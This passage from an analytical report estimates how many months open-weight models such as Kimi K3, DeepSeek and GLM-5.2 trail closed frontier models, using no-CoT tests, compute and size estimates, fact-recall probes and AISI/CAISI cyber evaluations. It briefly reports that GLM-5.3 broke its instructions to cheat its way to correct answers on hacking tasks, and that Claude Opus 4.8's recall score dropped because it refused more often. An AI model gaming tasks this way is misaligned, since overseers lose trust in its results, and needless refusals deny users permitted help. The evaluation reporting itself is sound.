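Greenblatt included two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. He also tested the models on 600 computer-generated arithmetic problems, each with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. The table gives the percentage of correct immediate answers.

| Model | Competition, shown once | Competition, five copies | Arithmetic, shown once | Arithmetic, ten copies |
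|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1 | 53.7 | 53.2 | 68.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 60.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (open-weight) | 31.6 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2 | 35.3 | 28.3 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open-weight) | 28.2 | 29.8 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
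| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.3 | 15.7 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 15.8 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 19.1 | 15.0 | 14.3 |

On the competition problems, both open-weight models scored far below Opus 4.5, but they were much older. To estimate their lags, we need to compare them with the closed models available when they came out.

DeepSeek released the first version of V3 in December 2024. The best earlier closed model in Greenblatt's results was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 26.1% with five copies, compared with 29.8% for V3. Even if Greenblatt used DeepSeek's update of March 2025, the best closed model he tested from before that date, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 27.3%. On these results V3 had no lag at all, whereas its lag was 3.5 months on the ECI and 9.8 months on the Intelligence Index. (Greenblatt has no score for OpenAI's o1, which might have been ahead.)

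Qwen3, which Alibaba first released in April 2025, scored 35.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had made available a month earlier, scored 46.9%, so Qwen3 trailed by at least about one month. But Qwen3 beat GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December.

These results don't fit the view that open-weight developers are especially far behind in pretraining, though their models look less impressive on arithmetic. Qwen3 did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4 on the competition problems, but on arithmetic with repeats it scored 15.5%, compared with 36.7% for Sonnet 4. Both open-weight models did about as well on arithmetic as GPT-4o.

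Newly generated arithmetic problems are very unlikely to appear in any training data, whereas competition problems often do. One plausible explanation for the difference is that DeepSeek and Alibaba trained on more competition mathematics, perhaps including some of these problems. In that case, the competition score would overstate how good their pretraining was in general. The arithmetic scores can't be used to estimate the lag more accurately, because Greenblatt gives no arithmetic scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which leaves a large gap in the data on closed models.

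Results for two models from 2024 and 2025 are also weak evidence about 2026 models. Greenblatt later applied this kind of test to Kimi K3 and, according to Zvi's *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was about eight months behind.

### Whether post-training changes immediate answers

OpenAI's models provide some of the best evidence for the original inference. Their scores on the competition problems when answering immediately rose only from 19.2% with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 20.9% with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Over nearly the same period, the models improved greatly when they could reason, and GPT-5, the predecessor of GPT-5.1, scored more than 20 points above GPT-4o on the ECI. Reinforcement learning on reasoning was a large part of OpenAI's work in those 18 months, but it seems to have barely improved immediate answers to these problems.

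Anthropic's models show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20.9%, and its October 2024 update, often called Sonnet 3.6, scored 21.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model with an extended thinking mode, scored 23.3%.

Nobody outside these companies knows which models share a base. GPT-5.1 may have had a smaller base model than GPT-4o, with post-training making up the difference. GPT-5.2 came out only a month after GPT-5.1 and scored 27.0%, or 31.0% with repeats. This could mean OpenAI had a new base model or had changed its post-training in a way that helped with immediate answers, but the scores alone can't show which.

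Post-training could raise or lower a model's score when it answers immediately. A model that trains on many short, correct solutions may learn to do several steps at once. Distillation could have the same effect, since a stronger model can supply a huge number of solved problems. If open-weight developers use more distillation than closed ones, the no-CoT test would make their pretraining look better than it is. But a model that has learned always to reason before answering may do unusually badly when it can't, which would make its pretraining look worse than it is.

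A no-CoT score also includes any gains from solved problems and synthetic reasoning that developers add late in pretraining or in mid-training. It is therefore closer to a measure of all training before reinforcement learning than of how well a model learned from ordinary text.

Comparing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, which share a base model, would test whether immediate answers depend almost entirely on pretraining. If they do, the two models should get nearly the same no-CoT score, despite their 20-point difference on DeepSWE. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would provide a second pair. If the newer model scored clearly higher in both pairs, the gains would show how many months of apparent "pretraining" progress a developer can get from post-training.

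### How much the estimated solving times matter

Greenblatt says the solving times, which Opus 4.5 estimated, seem roughly reasonable, but that real measurements of people would be better. Opus 4.5 may well misjudge how long students take, and it was also one of the main subjects of the test.

This is a serious problem for the claim that Opus 4.5 can do 3.5 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything, but it matters much less for the lag. If every time estimate is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon doubles and the ratio between any two horizons stays the same.

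Errors can also cancel out if Opus 4.5 exaggerates the differences between short and long problems. Suppose that when one problem really takes four times as long as another, Opus 4.5 estimates that it takes 16 times as long. The gap between two models, measured in doublings, would then be twice as large as it should be. But the frontier would also seem to double its horizon twice as fast, every 9 months instead of every 18. The formula multiplies the gap by the doubling time, so the lag is unchanged.

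The minutes are only an intermediate step, since the lag depends on when closed models first did as well on the same problems. Errors in the estimated times matter when they affect some models more than others. For example, Opus 4.5 might underestimate how long geometry problems take, and one developer's models might be especially bad at geometry. The estimates are also least reliable for problems that take under half a minute, and the set has few of those. Greenblatt therefore left out GPT-3.5 and two of Anthropic's small Haiku models when he compared horizons, and the method would work badly for any equally weak open-weight model.

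### Arithmetic, facts and other kinds of question

The competition set is small and relies heavily on arithmetic. Greenblatt found that repeating the problem also helped on word problems whose arithmetic would be trivial for a person. But he points out that arithmetic might still limit the models on those problems, even if people find other parts harder. If so, a developer could shorten a model's lag by months by improving only its mental arithmetic.

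Greenblatt's other no-CoT test, described in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), uses factual questions. A typical one is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, and answer without writing down the number. Greenblatt calls this a two-hop question because the model must look up one fact to find the next. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31%, and GPT-4, from 2023, 9.7%.

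On this test Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.5 was ahead on both kinds of mathematics. An open-weight model with a horizon between theirs would be ahead of the newer model but behind the older one. The formula cannot give a sensible lag from these two models because it relies on later models having longer horizons.

The choice of facts also affects the scores. When Greenblatt used facts that he expected to be better known, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. The gap shrank from 29 points to one, although the form of the questions was the same. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini 3 Pro is much better at recalling obscure award winners.

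METR faced the same issue when it changed the set of tasks behind its time horizons in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that this slightly changed the quantity being estimated, and stressed the importance of defining the range of tasks. A no-CoT lag should likewise be reported with a description of the questions. Other researchers can check a claim such as "eight months behind on immediate answers to school competition problems." The broader claim "eight months behind in pretraining" assumes that other subjects would give a similar lag, and the results on fact questions suggest that they might not.

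### Different prompts and models that always reason

Greenblatt could not prompt every model in the same way. Anthropic's service let him start Claude's reply with "Answer:", so the next thing Claude wrote had to be its answer. For most other models, he put "Answer:" at the end of his own message and relied on them to follow the instructions.

This may have given the Claude models a small advantage over DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. Scores can be very sensitive to such details. On a set of questions that required adding two numerical facts, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% when the prompt had no examples and showed the question once. Repeating the question five times raised the score to 84.7%. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can remove this difference, because they can start the model's reply however they like.

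Gemini 3 Pro was harder to test because Google doesn't let users switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and marked an answer as wrong if it came with any reasoning. He also used 20 examples because that made the model reason less often. This unusual set-up could have lowered its scores. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without OpenRouter reporting it, which would have raised them. On the arithmetic problems, adding filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 31.8%, while most other capable models improved, so its results are probably less reliable than the rest.

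Since then, more closed models have lost the option to answer without reasoning. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute to the settings in its testing software, lists which models allow it:

| | Reasoning can be switched off | Reasoning always stays on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Haiku 5.5 | Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and other Fable 5.x models; Opus 5.5 |
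| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Google | Some Flash models | Gemini Pro models |
| xAI | | Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 |
| Open-weight developers | Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models through the hosting company Fireworks | gpt-oss models through Fireworks |

The setting doesn't work with some other hosting companies, because the institute's software leaves out the request for no reasoning and the model reasons as usual. An evaluator who didn't notice would record a score achieved with reasoning as one achieved without it, which could make an open-weight model appear years ahead of its real level.

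Evaluators can therefore still run no-CoT tests on the leading Chinese models, but not in the ordinary way on several of the best closed ones. They can still estimate the lag of an open-weight model if an older closed model has already reached its score. For example, a new model with a horizon of 3.5 minutes matches Opus 4.5, however good Fable 5.2 may be. But once an open-weight model passes the last closed models that evaluators could test, evaluators have to extend the old trend to guess when a closed model first reached its level. If closed models' horizons have doubled faster than once every nine months, a closed model reached that level earlier than the trend suggests, and the estimated lag will be too short.

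## Judging pretraining from size, computing power and stored knowledge

Larger models trained with more computing power generally predict text better and store more obscure facts. Besides using no-CoT tests, analysts therefore look past post-training by judging an open-weight model's pretraining from its prediction error, its size and training compute, or how much it has memorised. They can measure most of these directly when they have the weights, but they usually have to guess for closed models.

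### Prediction error on unseen text

The most direct test of pretraining is how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data. At every position, the model gives each possible next token a probability. The evaluator looks up the probability p of the token that actually came next and averages over the whole text:

loss = average of −ln(p)

A lower loss is better. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e^loss. A model with a perplexity of 18 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. *Complex KDA* (2026), a study of the main type of attention layer in Kimi K3, reports that one conventional model had a perplexity of 17.99 on text held back from its training collection and 24.15 on Wikipedia text.

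Measuring loss requires no grader or harness, and every token supplies a little evidence. Developers use it to choose between designs. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot varied the number of experts, which are separate blocks of parameters, only a few of which the model uses for each token. Adding experts consistently lowered the loss when training compute was held fixed, and Moonshot used 384 in Kimi K2, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3.

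To compare developers' models fairly, analysts should measure loss on text that is newer than both models' training data and does not resemble one developer's data more than the other's. Models divide text into tokens differently, so analysts should compare loss per character. They should test base models, because post-training shifts a model's probabilities towards the style of an assistant.

All of this is feasible when developers publish their base models. Closed developers rarely do, and their services typically return text without token probabilities, as Nikolić (2026) points out in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*. An analyst can show that one open-weight base model predicts text better than another, but usually can't find the date when a closed model first did as well.

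### Training compute

Without prediction error, many analysts turn to computing power. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Pretraining takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), K2 has 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

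A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on fewer tokens or a small model on more. The lowest loss comes from increasing both in roughly equal proportion, which researchers call compute-optimal training. If a model with N active parameters trains on r tokens for each of them, then:

training compute ≈ 6 × r × N²

At a fixed number of training tokens per active parameter, compute grows with the square of the active parameters, so four times the compute trains a model twice as large. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* assumes 120 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, 10^27 FLOP would train a model with about 1.2 trillion active parameters.

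Training compute is hard to infer from size alone, because developers often depart from the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. They do this because a smaller model that trains for longer is cheaper to run. K2 trained on about 484 tokens per active parameter, four times the ratio in that comment. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, but Moonshot's launch announcement didn't say how many tokens it was trained on. Its pretraining would have taken about 8 × 10^24 FLOP at 120 tokens per parameter, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP at K2's ratio.

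### How large Kimi K3 is

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, like most large open-weight models of 2026. For each token, a small part of the network called a router selects 16 of K3's 896 routed experts. Every token also passes through some shared experts.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
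| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |

The DeepSeek figures come from *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. K3 uses a slightly larger share of its parameters for each token than K2 does, although Moonshot AI describes K3's mixture of experts as sparser than before. The shared experts help explain the larger share. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* says they work at the model's full width, while the routed experts work on a smaller, compressed version of each token.

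*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports, from the released configuration file, that 69 of K3's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which condenses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. The other 24 can attend to every earlier token. The formula for training compute leaves out the computation this requires, which rises with the length of the text, so the formula should be more accurate for K3 than for a model that attends to every earlier token in all its layers.

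### The argument that K3 is much smaller than Claude Opus

K3's 2.8 trillion parameters led some observers to compare it with Anthropic's largest models. Vladimir Nesov, who forecast a 240-trillion-parameter model in 2028 (mentioned in *Reevaluating AI 2027 timelines takeoff alignment and China*), disagreed in an online discussion before Moonshot disclosed the number of active parameters. He argued that active parameters matter far more than total parameters, as long as the developer trains on enough tokens.

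Nesov estimated that having about 30 times as many total parameters as active ones has the same effect as using about six times the training compute. Since compute grows with the square of the active parameters, this is equivalent to having √6, or about 2.45, times as many active parameters. He guessed that K3 had 65 billion active parameters, which would make it equivalent to a dense model with about 160 billion parameters.

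Nesov's guess of 65 billion was too low. Sixteen of 896 experts would account for 50 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters, and he had added 15 billion for the parts of the model outside the experts. When Moonshot gave the real figure of 104 billion, he said the shared experts had turned out to be very big. The table shows how much this changes the comparison with his guesses for two closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 (the restricted counterpart of Fable 5).

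| | First guess | Disclosed figure |
|---|---|---|
| K3's active parameters | 65 billion | 104 billion |
| K3's effective active parameters (× 2.45) | 160 billion | 255 billion |
| How many times larger Opus 4.8 would be | 6 | 3.8 |
| How many times larger Mythos 5 would be | 14 | 8.8 |
| Opus 4.8's advantage in effective compute | 36-fold | 14-fold |

The disclosed figure leaves the order of the three models unchanged but removes more than half of Opus 4.8's supposed advantage in compute. By one estimate, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 14-fold from 2022 to 2024. At that pace, K3 trails Opus 4.8 by 2.7 years of compute growth under the first guess, but by two years under the disclosed figure.

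Even a two-year lag is hard to reconcile with K3's performance, which was about eight months behind the frontier by the no-CoT estimate. Either Anthropic's models are smaller than Nesov thinks, or Moonshot's data and methods make up for much of the difference in compute, or both.

The weakest part of the argument is the sizes of the closed models, which Anthropic has not published. Nesov guessed 650 billion active parameters for Opus 4.8 and 1.3 trillion for Mythos 5 from the hardware he thought Anthropic had, then checked that Anthropic's prices would leave a plausible profit. He calculated a gross margin on Opus 4.8 of 83–84% with 650 billion active parameters, and only slightly more, 87–89%, with 400 billion. Outsiders don't know the margin precisely enough to choose between the two sizes. If Opus 4.8 has 400 billion active parameters, it is only two to three times larger than K3 in effective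 terms.

### Inferring size from famous books

Nikolić instead tried to infer the size of closed models from their answers. His method relies on texts so popular that they appear many times in nearly every developer's training data. A model with more parameters can memorise such texts more accurately.

He chose 37 texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the Bible, plus four recent, obscure works for comparison. The model received a fragment of 4 to 24 words and had to give the next word without reasoning first. He put each fragment into five differently worded prompts and counted it as correct if at least one of the five replies was right. He used 100 fragments at each of six lengths from every text, which made 123,000 prompts per model.

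The result is a list of 444 accuracy figures for each model. Nikolić used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of figures that best separates the models, to reduce the list to a single index, z. He then fitted a curve to 19 open-weight models without experts:

size in billions of parameters = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two. He therefore halves the estimate to get a cautious lower bound. He also compares models in pairs to see whether one predicts the texts significantly better than another of known size. The final lower bound is the higher of the two results.

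All the bounds were valid for 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Nikolić then tested 21 closed models. The table shows some of the results, in billions of parameters.

| Model | True size | Estimate before halving | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 1,000 | 667 | 405 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (open-weight) | 670 | 434 | 405 |
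| MiMo-V2-Pro (Xiaomi) | 1,000 | 198 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Undisclosed | 866 | 433 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Undisclosed | 638 | 405 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Undisclosed | 563 | 405 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | Undisclosed | 435 | 217 |
| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | 163 | 111 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 139 | 111 |

Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have stopped making its main models larger, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 have the same bound of 111 billion parameters. The evidence for this is thin, because MiMo-V2-Pro also has that bound and its true size is a trillion. Several of the higher bounds are exactly 405 billion because that was the size of the largest model available for the paired comparisons.

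The method leaves out models that always reason, including Google's Gemini Pro models. It also underestimates a model if heavy fine-tuning has made it forget literature, or if its developer has removed copyrighted or classic texts from its memory.

Accuracy on the texts is more useful than inferred size for estimating a lag. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the following month. A leading open-weight model was therefore close to the frontier at recalling classic texts. But every developer has these texts, so the test is little help in judging who has better data on obscure subjects.

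### Recall of rare facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on obscure facts, such as the founding year of a little-known university or the field of a computer scientist with few citations. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them. Earlier research suggests that models can store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and compared the scores of 93 open-weight models with their sizes. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters 41%. K3's large total parameter count therefore probably helps it more on this kind of test than you would expect from Nesov's argument about effective compute.

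GLM-5.2 scored 72.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released 14 months earlier, scored 77.2%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%. The lag of at least 14 months may mostly reflect GLM-5.2's size, since it descends from GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) found a similar weakness in another mid-sized model. Its 375-billion-parameter open-weight model did well on agent tasks but scored below all three closed models on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall.

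Li's results don't include K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A model of that size that followed the general trend would score about 79%, close to the 79.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025. That would put K3 about 16 months behind in factual recall. But Li's 90% interval extends about eight points in each direction, so K3 could be level with Claude Opus 4.5 or ahead of GPT-5.5, and only a direct test would show where it stands.

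A model's score also depends on how often it refuses to answer and whether it thinks before answering. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, down from Opus 4.5's 71.1%, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals. Thinking before answering raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, which on Li's scale corresponds to a 12-fold increase in size, although the weights were the same.

The sizes Li inferred for closed models are even less certain. The first version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that the code raised negative scores to zero, although Li's paper said it did not. This made small models look better. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion, but Benjamin and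 Lawrence took this as a sign that the method was fragile, not as a better estimate.

Li replied that an AI agent had helped produce the paper in about four days. He listed other combinations of settings, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper estimates 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The link between size and recall in open-weight models held up in the reanalysis, so the test is still useful for comparing models' knowledge directly.

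### What better training efficiency changes

Moonshot says that K3's new architecture and improved training and data recipes made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for Kimi K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains scaling efficiency as the improvement in the model for a given amount of compute. Moonshot would have needed about 2.5 times as much compute to match K3 with K2's methods.

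By the square rule, this is worth √2.5, or about 1.6, times as many active parameters. K3's 104 billion would be equivalent to about 164 billion in a model built like K2. The effect is as large as the error in Nesov's first guess, so comparing two models by size alone can be badly misleading. (Multiplying the 2.5 by Nesov's factor of six would be a mistake, because both include some of the benefit of using many experts.)

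The claim also suggests how much Moonshot's pretraining advanced in a year. If K3 trained on as many tokens as K2, it used 3.25 times as much compute, or about 8 times as much after adjusting for efficiency. If it trained on as many tokens per active parameter as K2, the adjusted figure is about 26 times.

However, the 2.5 is Moonshot's own figure, and it compares K3 only with an older Kimi model. Closed developers also improve their methods. If Anthropic became 2.5 times as efficient over the same year, Moonshot's improvement would only have kept the gap from growing.

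Greater efficiency may not help equally with everything a model learns in pretraining. Li compared open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that factual recall had not improved significantly among models of the same size. Scores on the science questions in GPQA Diamond rose by about two points a month at a given size, though some of that gain came from post-training. Moonshot could therefore catch up in reasoning through better methods but still need a larger model to catch up in factual knowledge.

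## Controlled tests of long tasks by public institutes and independent evaluators

A model's size, training compute and factual recall are poor predictors of whether it can finish a long task, so evaluators have to test this directly. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have done so for open-weight and closed models. Their longest tasks are in cyber security, where governments want to know how soon models that anyone can download will match the skills of closed ones.

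### What the evaluator controls

The scores in a developer's comparison often come from several companies that used different tools and time limits. In a controlled test, one evaluator gives every model the same tasks, tools and budget, and scores all the results the same way.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the models as agents in the same basic harness. On two benchmarks, it limited each attempt to one million weighted tokens. Each token the model wrote counted as 1, and each distinct input token counted as 0.23. Every input token, including text the model had already processed, added a further 0.02. A model that wrote 400,000 tokens and took in one million distinct ones would reach the limit after 18.5 million input tokens in all.

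Unequal budgets can distort a lag badly. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which Lyptus Research measured time horizons on 291 hacking tasks. With two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours. With ten million, its horizon was 10.5 hours. The horizons of the best models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was worth:

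5.7 × log2(10.5 ÷ 3.1) = 10 months of progress

Lyptus estimated that open-weight models were 5.7 months behind the frontier. An evaluator who gave the larger budget only to the closed models could have reported a lag of more than a year.

Faulty hosting can lower a model's scores. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on its own servers. It then reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics exam, so faulty hosting is unlikely to have lowered GLM-5.2's scores. Ihle's private tests often relied on outside hosting companies.

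An evaluator who has the full record of a run can also see how the model got its answer. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, caught GLM-5.3 breaking its instructions to solve some tasks. A program that checked only the final answers would have marked those tasks correct.

Even the institutes' tests leave some factors uncontrolled. Some of CAISI's benchmarks are public, so developers could have trained on them. CAISI also ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

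### Short tasks and long simulated attacks

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months.

The new estimate combines two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each measuring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

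The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model must attack from beginning to end without help. "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a planned attack of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
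| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |

Both models were further behind on the long attack, and V4 Pro's result there falls outside the headline range. Sonnet 4.5 did better than V4 Pro and was not the best closed model of its time at hacking, so V4 Pro trailed by at least seven months.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until about step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost the ability to plan over such a long task. It treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the token limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks.

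The evidence that the gap has narrowed is moderate. AISI tested only two open-weight models in 2026 and has not published the 2025 results in detail, and the old and new ranges overlap. Over roughly the same period, Ihle's estimates of the lag in other skills grew.

Models given the same token budget also cost different amounts to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 71 V4 Pro runs. If AISI had given every model the same amount of money instead, the open-weight models might have come out closer to the frontier.

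### The American estimates, inside and outside cyber security

CAISI combines its results using a simpler version of item response theory than Epoch AI does, estimating a difficulty for each question but not a slope. It scales its scores so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success. If one model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, a model 400 points higher has a 91% chance, or odds of ten to one.

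On this scale, GLM-5.2's overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released 187 days (6.1 months) before Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the eight-month lag for V4 Pro. Both lags are close to those on the ECI (6.9 and 8.5 months) and much longer than those on the Intelligence Index. The CAISI and ECI estimates are only partly independent, because CAISI and Epoch AI use related methods and some of the same benchmarks.

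In hacking alone, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 131 days (4.3 months) older. AISI had also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on short tasks.

CAISI also has a private test of longer programming work, called PortBench. A model receives a working command-line tool and must rewrite it in another language. CAISI then runs hidden tests on the new version. The table compares the results with those on SWE-bench Verified, the public programming test that OpenAI no longer recommends.

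| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 75.3% | 41.7% |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and by 36 on PortBench. CAISI reports that it did significantly worse on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, so its lag on that test was more than 4.3 months. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability higher, roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

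PortBench is secret, but it also requires different work from SWE-bench Verified, so the result doesn't prove that Z.ai trained on the public questions. Opus 4.8 also fell well behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench, despite beating it on the public test. Some developers, including Anthropic at the time, may have trained their models less on rewriting whole programs.

CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, showed a similar contrast between subjects. The model scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, against 90.2% for Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older. On CVE-Bench, a hacking test, K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%.

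On another hacking test, Cybench, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5%, ahead of Opus 4 (46.9%) and K2 Thinking (40.0%). CAISI's trend lines compare American models with Chinese ones, so they can leave out an American open-weight model that is ahead of the Chinese ones in a particular skill.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before it released the weights. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months. A delay that long can use up most of the warning that a lag of four to seven months provides.

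The assessment used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model earns partial credit for each stage of an attack it completes. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

That 44-point difference can't be converted into months because the American models are unnamed, so their release dates are unknown. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes GPT-5.5, which was released on 23 April and scored 40.7% on ExploitBench. A closed model had therefore passed K3's level at least 95 days before K3's weights came out. The two reports may have used different settings, since GLM-5.2's score differs by almost three points between them, but GPT-5.5's lead over K3 is larger than that.

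The gap is wider when only complete successes count. The best American models managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while K3 never did. A score of zero is of little use for estimating a lag, since much older models would also score zero. The partial credits at least place K3 above GLM-5.2 and below GPT-5.5.

On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. In earlier tests, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. If the conditions were the same, Mythos Preview was the first closed model known to have passed K3's average. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April, which would put K3 between three and four months behind. If we treat 16 and 17 steps as a tie, K3 trailed Opus 4.6 by 5.7 months.

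Either figure fits the institutes' conclusion that K3 was "significantly below" the frontier, because closed models had improved so much at long attacks since the spring that a model only a few months behind could be more than 11 steps short.

The average number of steps is a rough measure, because going from 11 to 17 steps may be much easier or harder than going from 17 to 23. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

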